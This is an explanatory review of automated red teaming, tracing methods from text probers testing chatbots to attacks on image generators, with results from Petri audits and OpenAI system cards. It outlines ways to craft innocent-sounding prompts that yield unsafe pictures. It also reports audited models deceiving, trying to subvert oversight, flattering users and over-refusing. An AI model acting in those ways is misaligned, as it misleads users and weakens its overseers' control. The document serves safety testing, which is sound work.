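# Extending model-driven adversarial testing from text to images, audio and video

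## Models testing models in text, from 2022

Model-driven adversarial testing uses one AI system to write tests that look for failures in another. It is a form of red teaming, a term from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. Developers use it alongside tests written by people, because a product with millions of users receives far more inputs than any group of testers can think up. Researchers developed the method for text in 2022 and have since extended it, unevenly, to models that process or generate images, audio or video.

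The method has three roles. The *prober* is a model that writes test inputs, called *probes*. The *target* is the model or product under test, which answers the probes as it would answer a user. The *judge* is a classifier or model that decides whether each answer counts as a failure. The *failure rate* is the share of probes whose answers the judge marks as failures. Some papers call the prober a "red LM", an "attacker" or an "auditor", and many call the failure rate the "attack success rate".

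A supermarket's recipe assistant, for example, must never suggest nuts to a customer who has mentioned a nut allergy. A member of staff might write thirty test questions in an afternoon. A prober instructed to write as such customers would can produce ten thousand, about birthday cakes, packed lunches and curries. The assistant answers them all, and the judge marks every answer whose ingredients include a nut. If it marks 120, the failure rate is 1.2%. The 120 answers are more useful than the percentage, because developers who read them may find that nearly all involve marzipan, which the assistant has failed to connect with almonds.

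The percentage can also mislead. If the prober wrote mostly about cakes, the test has poor *coverage*, meaning that its probes reach only a small share of the possible failures. If the developers respond by making the assistant turn away anyone with an allergy, the failure rate falls to zero, but the assistant now refuses requests that the policy allows, which is called *over-refusal*. The judge may be wrong too. It can be a list of forbidden words, a large general-purpose model with a written rubric, or a *guard model*, which developers train to label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

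Some tests look for unwanted content, such as nuts in a recipe, and the judge can point to the offending words. Other tests look for misbehaviour that can't be identified from a single sentence, such as flattering a user, hiding a mistake or resisting shutdown. The two kinds of test need different probes and judges, so a report that a model "passed red teaming" means little unless the writer says which kind was used.

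### Media going in and media coming out

A *modality* is a kind of signal that a model takes in or produces: text, image, audio or video. Adding one to the recipe assistant changes the test differently depending on where the new signal enters.

Suppose customers can photograph their cupboard and ask what to cook. The target is now a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The judge still reads text, though it may need the photograph to determine whether the answer was wrong. Probing is harder than judging here because a person or a program must supply the pictures.

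If the assistant instead draws the finished dish from a written request, the prober can still write sentences, but the judge has to look at a picture and spot the flaked almonds. A voice assistant listens and speaks, so both the prober and the judge need help to keep working in text.

That help is usually *conversion*, which means turning an existing text probe into another modality, for instance by having a speech synthesiser read it aloud. Conversion takes little work and reuses old test sets, but it can only test what text could already test. A *native probe* is composed in the other modality and would lose its point if reduced to text. An example is a photograph of a crowded shelf, with a jar of almond butter half hidden at the back and the typed question "Is all of this safe for me?" If the tester wrote out the contents of the shelf, the model would no longer have to spot the jar. A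 similar shortcut on the output side is *transcript scoring*, in which the judge considers only the words spoken in an audio or video output. A transcript of the voice assistant's reply would show whether it mentioned almonds but would leave out a mocking tone.

### The 2022 method

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes model-driven adversarial testing for text. The team, at DeepMind and New York University, used models because testing by hand is expensive and people overlook things. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the kind those users tried.

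Their procedure has three stages:

1. The prober, written $p_r(x)$, generates many probes $x$.
2. The target, $p_t(y \mid x)$, produces a reply $y$ to each.
3. The judge, $r(x,y)$, estimates whether the reply is harmful given the probe, and the researchers collect the probes that led to harmful replies.

The method doesn't require access to the internals of the target or the judge. The judge doesn't have to be a neural network; a few lines of code that search for a social security number are enough. The team's one requirement for the probes was that they be well-formed natural language. Earlier automatic attacks had often produced odd or unintelligible strings of characters that happened to make a model fail. A failure triggered by a fluent question is better evidence of a problem that users will encounter.

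The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot made by putting a hand-written introduction in front of Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The prober was also Gopher, but with a different introduction. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher that the team trained further on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots into offensive remarks. The judge labelled 84.5% of utterances correctly.

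Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing probes. In *zero-shot* generation, they gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue, sampling repeatedly until they had 500,000 different questions. This method needed no examples or training, and finding a suitable opening for a new topic typically took a few minutes.

*Stochastic few-shot* generation reuses questions from the zero-shot run. Before asking for a new question, the team placed five earlier ones in the list, drawn at random but favouring those that had worked. The chance of drawing a question was proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/T}$, where $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for the reply and $T = 0.1$. A question with a score of 0.9 is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.1.

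In *supervised learning*, the team trained the prober on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, so that it would write more questions like them. They made only one pass through the data to keep the questions varied.

*Reinforcement learning* drops the fixed examples. The prober writes a question, the target replies, and the prober receives a reward of $-\log(1 - r(x,y))$, which grows with the judge's confidence that the reply is offensive: about 0.7 when the judge gives even odds, about 4.6 when it is 99% sure. Training then shifts the prober towards questions that earn more. The danger is that it finds one winning question and writes it for ever. To hold this in check, the team added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the prober's current choice of next words with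 the choices it made at the start of this training, when it was still the supervised model. In symbols, with $p_0$ for that starting model, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_r \,\|\, p_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the expected reward rises. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A high value keeps the prober close to its old habits, and a low value lets it chase the reward. The team tried 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

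### What half a million questions found

The zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. For comparison, the team also ran the 2,598 conversation-opening questions that people had written for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a question shares with others from the same source, so a lower score means more variety.

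| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Questions themselves offensive (%) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 2.3 | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7 | 7.1 | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7 | 9.0 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 19.5 | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 18.9 | 84.4 |
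| Human adversaries | 11.7 | 35.6 | 48.5 |

With the weakest penalty, the failure rate was 42.3%, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The prober kept asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, because that question often made it fail. The 42.3% therefore mostly measures one weakness. A developer who wants to know how the chatbot fails learns more from the zero-shot run, even though its failure rate was less than a tenth as high. The later comparisons across media need the same caution, because a failure rate depends on how strongly the prober was optimized to cause failures and how varied its attempts were.

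At α = 0.4 the trained prober roughly matched the human adversaries on both difficulty and variety, but only 13.5% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with more than a third of the human questions. With zero-shot generation, most failures came from questions that the judge considered inoffensive (3.1 of 3.7 percentage points), compared with about a quarter of failures for the human questions (3.1 of 11.7). The prober's questions showed that ordinary small talk could also draw offensive replies, and 37 of the 100 phrases most closely tied to such replies did not appear in the human dataset.

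The prober's size mattered little. A prober with 7 billion parameters drew offensive replies with 4.3% of its zero-shot questions and 13.4% of its few-shot questions, and the few-shot questions were more varied than the large model's.

The team sorted the 18,444 questions that had produced failures into 100 clusters by the words they contained, and found that the chatbot tended to go along with dubious premises, such as a day without rules or consequences. One tasteless joke it told appeared 546 times in the training data, where a developer could delete it.

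Changing the judge let the team look for different harms. To test for leaks of training data, they searched the replies to the same 500,000 questions for any run of thirteen words that also appeared in the training text, and found 1,709 such replies. In 821 of them, the passage appeared only once in the training data, so text did not have to be repeated there to leak. To test for leaks of contact details, they had the prober write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number and used a search pattern as the judge. The chatbot gave phone numbers in 3,206 replies. Of the 2,790 distinct numbers, 479 were in its training data, including around 200 helplines, some of which it recommended in the wrong context. A similar test found 1,006 replies containing social security numbers, one of which was possibly real.

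In a further experiment, the prober wrote the names of 10,000 groups of people and 100,000 question templates to slot them into, and the team compared how offensively the chatbot spoke about each group. It was more offensive about white men than about Jains or Sufi Muslims, which the team attributed to the hand-written introduction. In another experiment, the prober and the chatbot held conversations of up to sixteen turns. With adversarial probers, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely.

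Perez and colleagues acknowledged limits to their method. A prober inherits the biases of its training text and will write rarely about some subjects, however many questions it produces. A flawed judge misses whole kinds of failure. For example, one trained on hate speech will not notice misinformation. If no probe succeeds, that is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of probe the prober wrote. They also pointed out that outsiders could attack commercial models with the same automated method. A developer's main advantage is that it can test the model before outsiders do, with unlimited queries and access to the training data.

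### From offensive replies to dispositions

In December 2022 Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, again with Perez as first author. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors* applied the method to behaviour rather than to content failures such as offensive language. Language models wrote thousands of multiple-choice questions about a model's own inclinations, and the target answered each with a single letter. This format nearly removes the need for a judge, because another model call decides in advance which letter would show the trait, and a program then compares the letters.

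The best-known result is that larger models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often told users what they wanted to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) places this finding at the start of research on sycophancy. In the test questions, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes them, a user briefly describes their background and beliefs, poses an argument and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user. Researchers were still using the questions in November 2026.

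Use over four years has also revealed weaknesses in the format. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a project from the summer 2024 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, examined 24,500 questions from the collection, covering 16 traits such as seeking power or wealth. People had written about a third of the questions and models had written the rest. A target should score about the same on both groups if they measure the same trait, but the scores differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the worst case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of human-written questions and 88% of model-written ones.

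In the project's own quality check, a model graded every question from 1 to 10 and gave the model-written ones a mean of 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. This suggests that the gap in results did not arise because the model's questions were worse. When the researchers generated new questions with a stronger model and steered them towards the topics that people had chosen, the gap in results shrank to two or three points. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from the topics covered, which changed the result even though the medium, trait and format stayed the same.

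The project also proposed a check that would work in any medium. The researchers instructed a model to answer each question as a very power-seeking system would, then as one that did not seek power at all. If the answer did not change, the question could not be used to distinguish the two, so they discarded or revised it.

### Petri: from single questions to audits

By 2025 many models could use software tools over long tasks, and putting a model in a situation and watching what it did was a more useful test than asking it multiple-choice questions about what it would do. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, as free software for running such tests. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a paragraph in plain English describing a situation to explore. The prober, which Petri's makers call the auditor, invents the details and plays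 the user, the employer who writes the target's instructions, and the software that the target believes it is operating. For example, if the target asks to read an inbox, the auditor makes up the emails.

The auditor can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try a different approach. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of the current manual, uses the example of a user in the early stages of a manic episode who wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. If the target responds with concern, the auditor can go back and present a milder version of the plan. Only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned attempt. At the end, the judge reads the whole transcript, in which messages are numbered for citation, and scores it on a list of behaviours.

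In its first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions against 14 leading models. The seeds covered deception, sycophancy, encouraging a user's delusions, cooperation with harmful requests, self-preservation, power-seeking and reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). The accompanying post, *Petri*, reports that the auditor drew out behaviours including autonomous deception and attempts to subvert oversight. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic cautioned that a precise comparison was difficult because Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was being tested.

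Transcripts showed that several target models, placed as agents inside invented companies, tried to report wrongdoing they found in the files. Anthropic varied the scenario one element at a time and found that the attempts depended on how much independence the target's instructions gave it, whether the company's leaders were complicit, and how serious the wrongdoing was. But some models also tried to report companies for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. They seem to have been following a familiar story pattern. Researchers who looked only at the failure rate would have counted those cases as principled whistleblowing.

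Later work on Petri has mostly aimed to make its tests more realistic. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to keep targets from noticing the test. In May, Anthropic passed development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), and a third version came out at the same time under the name Inspect Petri. According to Anthropic, the move should make the results credible to the rest of the industry, which is a fair concern when a developer's tool ranks that developer's model first. Version 3 separates the auditor from the target so that users can change either one, and an add-on called Dish runs the target with the real instructions and surrounding software of a deployed product. A companion tool, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, generates the seed instructions itself from a description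 of a behaviour such as sycophancy. Like the model-written evaluations of 2022, it automates the writing of tests, but it produces whole scenarios instead of two-option questions.

### Which modalities Petri accepts

Meridian Labs' Inspect Petri works entirely in text. Its home page, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds, 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns per audit. The options in the *inspect_petri* reference show that seeds are text. According to *inspect_petri.target*, the auditor's standard commands for sending the target user messages, system messages and tool results accept only text strings. *Auditor Tools* describes the auditor's nine standard tools, none of which makes or sends pictures or recordings. The release notes up to version 3.0.9, published in May 2026, mention no work on images, audio or video.

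Petri runs on Inspect, an evaluation framework that is less restricted. *Multimodal*, a page in the Inspect manual by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how Inspect can pass images, audio, video and PDF files to models that accept them, and receive images from some OpenAI and Google models. Inspect supports fewer models for audio and video input than for images. Audio input works with certain models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and video input works only with Google's Gemini models.

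A programmer could probably join the two. Petri allows custom tools for the auditor and custom versions of the target, and it has a general command for passing data that the standard commands do not cover. Someone could write a tool that places a photograph in a user message, but they would also have to find or generate photographs that suit a scenario the auditor is improvising, and make sure that the judge receives them too. The code for delivering images or sound is therefore a smaller gap than the lack of an auditor that can improvise them as easily as it improvises the contents of an inbox.

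### What the text method relies on

Petri's developers could have added an image command in an afternoon. They stayed with text because it has five practical advantages, which the 2022 study relied on but barely discussed.

Gopher wrote the questions and answered them, and a smaller Gopher model marked the answers, all in text, so nothing had to be translated between them. This matters even more in long conversations, where each reply from the target becomes part of the prober's next input. Perez and colleagues saw another benefit in using the target as its own prober, which is that the problems a model has are likely to overlap with the problems it can find. For example, the prober asked about an organisation whose email address the target had memorised. A model that can read a picture often cannot draw one, so outside text the prober is usually a different system with different blind spots,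 or several systems in a chain.

Sampling was cheap, so tests could be large enough to find rare failures. Offensive replies were common enough to show up in a few hundred questions, but leaks of training data appeared in about one reply in 300, and a possibly real social security number appeared only once. Long audits had already made testing in text more expensive. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) began with Petri's 181 seeds, set aside 32 that did not suit the experiment and ran a random 50 of the rest to save money. Images, audio and video cost more than text to generate, transmit, store and judge. UK AISI notes, for example, that Inspect uploads audio and video to Google as separate files before a Gemini model can use them, and that logs full of media can become unwieldy.

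The probes read as natural. Language models write fluently by default, and in text, fluency is a rough but useful sign that a real user might type the same thing. An auditor model's inventions can still seem unrealistic, and Petri has an optional filter that scores each of the auditor's moves for realism and blocks those below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Outside text, seeming natural is an unreliable sign of realism. A picture can look ordinary to a person and still contain tiny pixel changes that no camera would produce, and a synthetic voice can speak a natural sentence in a way that no customer would.

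Perez and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU, a simple count of shared word sequences that takes seconds to compute and was enough to detect the collapse into questions about invisibility. They acknowledged its limits and confirmed the ranking with three other statistics, also based on counting words. Other media have nothing so obvious to count. Two photographs of the same jar of almond butter may have hardly a pixel in common, and two recordings of one sentence can differ at every instant while testing exactly the same thing.

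Finally, the judge learned from labelled examples in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which already existed and covered the right language and harm. The team found that classifiers that ignored the earlier part of a conversation, such as Google's Perspective API, did poorly. Detecting phone numbers and copied passages required no training because a search pattern was enough, but a search pattern cannot find almonds in a drawing. Labels on text also can't teach a judge to interpret a gesture, a tone of voice or an innocent caption under the wrong picture, so each modality needs its own labelled collection. Where none exists, testers use general-purpose models, whose errors are harder to spot.

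## Image generators: text requests with pictures to judge, from 2022

Image generators were the easiest non-text systems to test with model-driven methods, because the test prompts are still text and only the judge has to assess images. By 2022 researchers already had classifiers that could detect nudity or gore, though not always reliably.

The new difficulty is that a harmless request can produce a harmful picture. If a customer asks the recipe assistant to draw a Bakewell tart, the picture shows flaked almonds even though the request doesn't mention nuts. OpenAI met this problem in 2022 while testing its image generator DALL·E 2, as Quaye, Parrish and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024). In one example, a request for toys produced realistic guns. OpenAI called such results "spurious content" and acknowledged that it had not tested for them nearly enough.

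When a prober writes an offensive question for a text model, it has at least some reason to expect an offensive reply. The most valuable probes for an image generator, however, are requests whose wording doesn't suggest that the picture will be offensive, so the prober can't identify them by reading them and has to learn from the pictures.

### Sending the verdict back to the prober

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Amazon, was the first widely used version of this loop. Its prober is GPT-Neo, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which starts with an instruction and four example prompts written by people. The prober writes a new prompt, the target draws it, and two classifiers score the picture. NudeNet detects nudity, and Q16 detects offensive content more generally. If either one flags the picture, the program may put the new prompt among the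 examples, and the prober then imitates it.

Perez and colleagues had also shown their prober examples that worked, but they drew them from a batch generated beforehand. FLIRT revises the examples as it goes, so one lucky success can lead to others. The design question is which example to discard. Mehrabi and colleagues tried four rules:

- *First in, first out* drops the oldest example. The human-written prompts soon disappear, and the prober can drift away from the original subject.
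- *Last in, first out* replaces only the newest example, so the rest keep the prober on its subject.
- *Scoring* keeps whichever set of examples has the highest total score.
- *Scoring-LIFO* replaces the newest example only if the new prompt improves the score, with a forced replacement if nothing has changed for a while.

The scoring rule can pursue several aims at once. At step $t$ the program considers the current list of examples and every list it could make by putting the new prompt in one of the places. It then keeps the best:

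$$X^{t+1} = \arg\max_{X} \sum_i \lambda_i \, O_i(X)$$

Each $O_i$ measures one aim, such as how unsafe the pictures are, how much the prompts differ or how harmless the prompts sound. The weights $\lambda_i$ set how much each aim counts.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and four "safe" versions that steer pictures away from unsafe content increasingly strongly. They ran each rule for 1,000 rounds from three sets of starting prompts. The table gives averages for the ordinary model and the strictest safe version, with the 2022 stochastic few-shot method for comparison.

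| Rule | Failure rate, ordinary (%) | Unique prompts (%) | Failure rate, strictest (%) | Unique prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 54.2 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Last in, first out | 63.1 | 94.2 | 33.3 | 97.2 |
| Scoring | 85.2 | 57.1 | 41.0 | 88.8 |
| Scoring-LIFO | 69.7 | 97.3 | 34.6 | 96.8 |
| Stochastic few-shot (2022) | 33.6 | 97.8 | 14.1 | 98.0 |

Feedback more than doubled the failure rate, but the comparison slightly overstates its advantage because the 2022 method had only 1,000 earlier prompts to choose examples from, compared with half a million in the original study. The prompts also became repetitive again. Scoring reached a failure rate of 90.8% against the medium-strength safe version, but fewer than a third of the prompts were unique. Adding variety as a second aim increased the number of different prompts but lowered the failure rate.

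The team then made harmless wording a second aim for the prober. Against ordinary Stable Diffusion, the share of its prompts that Perspective API rated as toxic fell from 82.7% to 6.7%, but 53.6% of the prompts still produced pictures that the classifiers flagged, down from 93.2%. A filter that reads only the request would have let most of these prompts through. Stable Diffusion's own filter checks the finished picture, but with it on, the scoring rule still produced a failure rate of 86.3%.

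All these figures depend on the two classifiers, so Mehrabi and colleagues simulated classifier errors by flipping 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels at random. Scoring still came out ahead. But random errors are easier to handle than consistent ones, because they don't favor any particular prompt. For example, if a classifier always mistakes beige cushions for skin, a prober in a feedback loop will learn to request them.

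### What people found by hand

From July to October 2023, Quaye and colleagues ran the first round of Adversarial Nibbler, a public competition to find prompts that seem safe but produce unsafe pictures. Participants typed a prompt, saw up to twelve pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted any picture they considered harmful, explaining what was wrong with it. Five professional raters then checked each submission. The scoring rewarded prompts that the raters judged safe and pictures that they judged unsafe, with a bonus for variety.

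The 214 participants tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 participants submitted 1,518 prompt-picture pairs. They reported using no deliberate trick in half the submissions. Among the rest, a common trick was to name something innocent that looks like something violent, such as a red liquid that resembles blood. Some prompts used a negative ("nothing gory") that had no effect on the generator. Others relied on cultural knowledge, such as what members of a religion may eat or drink, so a viewer without it would see nothing wrong with the picture.

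A prober could in principle find all of these, but its judge would have to recognise them, and even people disagreed. Participants marked 407 submissions as stereotyped or biased, but at least three of the five raters agreed in only three cases. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people judge stereotypes by their own background and experience. If so, a classifier trained on the raters' labels would miss nearly all the stereotypes and biases that participants had marked.

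Only about 31% of the submissions met the competition's own standard of a safe prompt with an unsafe picture, if a prompt or picture counts as safe when a majority of votes were "safe" and as unsafe otherwise. In many of the others, the raters guessed the participant's aim from the wording. Automatic text classifiers were worse at spotting such intent. They passed 504 prompts that the raters considered unsafe, and 87% of those had produced unsafe pictures.

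The competition had the usual weaknesses of manual testing. One participant tried 7,161 prompts and accounted for more than a third of the submissions, so the researchers sampled that person's work to keep it from dominating the analysis. Most participants came from North America or Asia, and hardly any came from Africa. Each rater spent about five minutes on a submission, for a total of more than 600 hours of checking in one round.

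### Training the prober, then letting it see

*ART* (NeurIPS 2024), by Guanlin Li and colleagues, uses an automatic prober to find the same kind of request, safe prompts that lead to harmful pictures, because ordinary users can stumble on those by accident. Li and colleagues describe it as the first automatic red-teaming framework for image generators. FLIRT came earlier, but it started from prompts that people had written to cause trouble. For ART, the team collected three large datasets to train the prober, which is built on LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Training takes more work than swapping examples in and out, and it ties the prober to the generators whose pictures it learned from.

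Another team, led by Boheng Li, published DREAM as a preprint in 2025 and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. DREAM trains a model of the whole distribution of prompts likely to cause failures, whereas FLIRT searches for one good prompt after another. Testers can then draw as many samples from DREAM's model as they need. This addresses coverage directly, because the aim is a varied set of prompts. The team also released sets of prompts for testing other image services.

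By September 2026 the prober could take the picture itself as input. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ADVPIE. Its prober is again LLaVA, without further training, and its judge is Gemma 3, a small open model from Google that also accepts images. The judge scores the prompt and the picture separately from −1 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and outputs the kind of harm and an explanation of a sentence or two. Besides the picture, the prober receives the most successful prompts so far and a comparison of its last two attempts.

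ADVPIE combines the two scores into one:

$$s = 0.8\, s_{\text{picture}} - 0.2\, s_{\text{prompt}}$$

If a picture scores 0.9, the total is 0.88 when the prompt sounded innocent and scored −0.8, but 0.54 when the prompt was blunt and scored 0.9. The program includes this total in a running average for each word fragment in the prompt. Fragments with high averages become more likely in the prober's next prompt, but the boost shrinks each time a fragment is reused, so that the prober doesn't repeat itself.

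Ma and colleagues started from 30 safe prompts in each of eleven categories of harm and gave every method 20 rounds. A probe counted as successful if OpenAI's text filter passed the prompt and a judge flagged at least one of three pictures. FLUX, an open generator, had a failure rate of 58.7% under ADVPIE, 49.3% under FLIRT and 43.8% under ART. The commercial Stable Diffusion service had a failure rate of 50.5% under ADVPIE and about 40% under the two older methods. For a fair comparison, the team rebuilt FLIRT around the same vision-language model and combined score, so its results here are not those of the 2023 version.

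Those figures may favour ADVPIE, because Gemma guided its prober during the search and then judged the final results. Under a different judge, LLaVA Guard, ADVPIE's failure rate on FLUX was 49.6%, and under Google's SafeSearch, which covers fewer kinds of harm, it was 1.2%. Three trained people also judged 220 prompt-picture pairs for each method and target. By majority vote, 11% of ADVPIE's pairs for FLUX were successes, against 5.5% for ART and 5% for FLIRT. The methods ranked in the same order, but the human figures were a fraction of those from Gemma and LLaVA Guard.

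The prober needed a record of what had worked as well as a view of the latest picture. In tests on one safe version of Stable Diffusion, Ma and colleagues removed the judge's feedback and left the prober with the pictures. The failure rate under Gemma fell from 37.7% to 27.3%. When they restored the explanations but withheld the earlier successes and the comparison, the rate fell further, to 21.8%, because the prober drifted towards prompts that were too blunt or had no effect.

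### How OpenAI tests its own image generators

Developers, unlike these researchers, can see which of their safeguards stopped a request. They also have to care about over-refusal, which none of the methods above measures. In March 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, the ability to generate images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three sets of tests. For the first, outside testers attacked the system by hand, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into tests that it could rerun automatically. For the second, a model wrote thousands more conversations from the text of OpenAI's content policies. The third consisted of requests meant to resemble everyday use.

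OpenAI measured the filters alone and then with the chat model, which can refuse to start drawing. On the conversations from human testers, the chat model's refusals lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal, the refusal of acceptable requests, from 5.9% to 14.4%. On the synthetic conversations, unsafe outputs fell from 3.1% to 2.5% and over-refusal rose from 10.1% to 17.0%. On the everyday requests, refusals made little difference, and the unsafe share was higher, at about 7%. OpenAI did not explain why it was higher.

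The human and synthetic results were similar, which OpenAI took as extra evidence that its policies worked consistently. But similar averages can come from different failures, and the instructions given to a prober affect what it finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one prober 45 versions of its instructions and launched 22,500 attacks on text models. Instructions that defined the harm led to fewer successful attacks, and those that included examples led to more. A written policy contains many definitions, so the tests of a prober working from one may be milder than they appear.

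The 2025 card also covers bias that shows only across many pictures, each of which would pass a content filter. OpenAI made requests for people without specifying their sex or race, such as "a doctor", and generated 20 pictures for each. GPT-4o produced both men and women for 46% of the requests for individuals, up from 35% for DALL·E 3, but 79% of the people it drew were men.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for it separates the effects of the safeguards more clearly. OpenAI tested the model with 3,112 adversarial prompts. A grading model rated every picture ten times, and by the consensus of its ratings, 685 pictures broke the rules. The picture filter would have caught 598 of these and the prompt filter 529, including 60 that the picture filter missed. Together they would have caught 658, leaving 27, or 0.87% of all the prompts.

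In the slower "thinking" mode, the model tends to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture, and only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, against 22.0% in the ordinary mode. But the filters caught 87.5% of the rule-breaking pictures instead of 96.1%, perhaps because the remaining violations were less obvious. As a result, 0.84% of all pictures made in thinking mode broke the rules and went undetected, about the same as in the ordinary mode.

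### Comparing 1.09% with 1.64%

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports the same kind of test for two new models. The table shows the results for one of them, Sunburst. "Safe" means that an adversarial prompt led to an acceptable picture, "blocked" means that the safeguards stopped it, and "unsafe shown" means that a violating picture would have reached the user.

| Category | Sunburst: safe (%) | Sunburst: blocked (%) | Sunburst: unsafe shown (%) | Images 2.0: unsafe shown (%) |
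|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 1.64 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 2.07 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 2.54 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 2.45 |
| Other | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 | 2.08 |

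Only about one in ten sexual prompts led to an acceptable picture, compared with nine in ten political prompts, and a single average covers both categories. On the sexual prompts, the safeguards were responsible for nearly all the safe outcomes.

The overall share of unsafe pictures fell by a third, from 1.64% to 1.09%, which looks like clear progress. OpenAI nevertheless marks the difference as not statistically significant. Both systems answered the same prompts, so the company used McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt on which the two systems had the same outcome. Only the disagreements count. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the old system showed an unsafe picture and $c$ the number on which only the new one did. If the systems were equally safe, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. For $n = b + c$ disagreements, the probability of a split at least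 as uneven as the observed one is

$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{n}{i} \frac{1}{2^n}$$

whenever $b$ and $c$ differ. By convention, a result is significant if $p$ is below 0.05.

In the sexual category, the fourfold improvement could easily be luck, because it rests on so few pictures. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages fit a set of 193, on which Images 2.0 showed four unsafe pictures and Sunburst one. If all five came from different prompts, $p = 2(1+5)/32 = 0.375$. If Sunburst's failure was on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed, then Images 2.0 alone failed on three prompts and Sunburst alone on none, which gives $p = 0.25$.

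The overall result rests on more prompts but has the same weakness. If there were 2,000 prompts, the two rates would mean about 33 unsafe pictures for Images 2.0 and 22 for Sunburst. If ten prompts defeated both models, another 23 would have defeated only Images 2.0 and 12 only Sunburst, and $p$ would be about 0.09. Sunburst may well be safer, and a larger test might show it, but the difference in this test could be due to chance.

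The rise in safe pictures, from 75.2% to 77.0%, was statistically significant, and so was the matching fall in blocked ones. These results also call for caution, because the card makes 60 comparisons with Images 2.0 and doesn't correct for their number. Twelve of the 60 were significant, whereas about three would be by chance even if nothing had changed.

Comparisons between cards are also unreliable. In April, Images 2.0 let through 0.87% of adversarial prompts. In September, as the baseline for 2.5, it let through 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't say why, but it could have changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards. The difference is larger than 2.5's improvement over 2.0. OpenAI has since added a card for Images 2.6 to its *Deployment safety* page, and the same caution applies to it.

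### Capability questions answered inside a picture

OpenAI also tests whether a model can provide information that would help someone cause serious harm. It prompted Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make a biological toxin, and a bioweapons expert examined them. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with high capability in biology.

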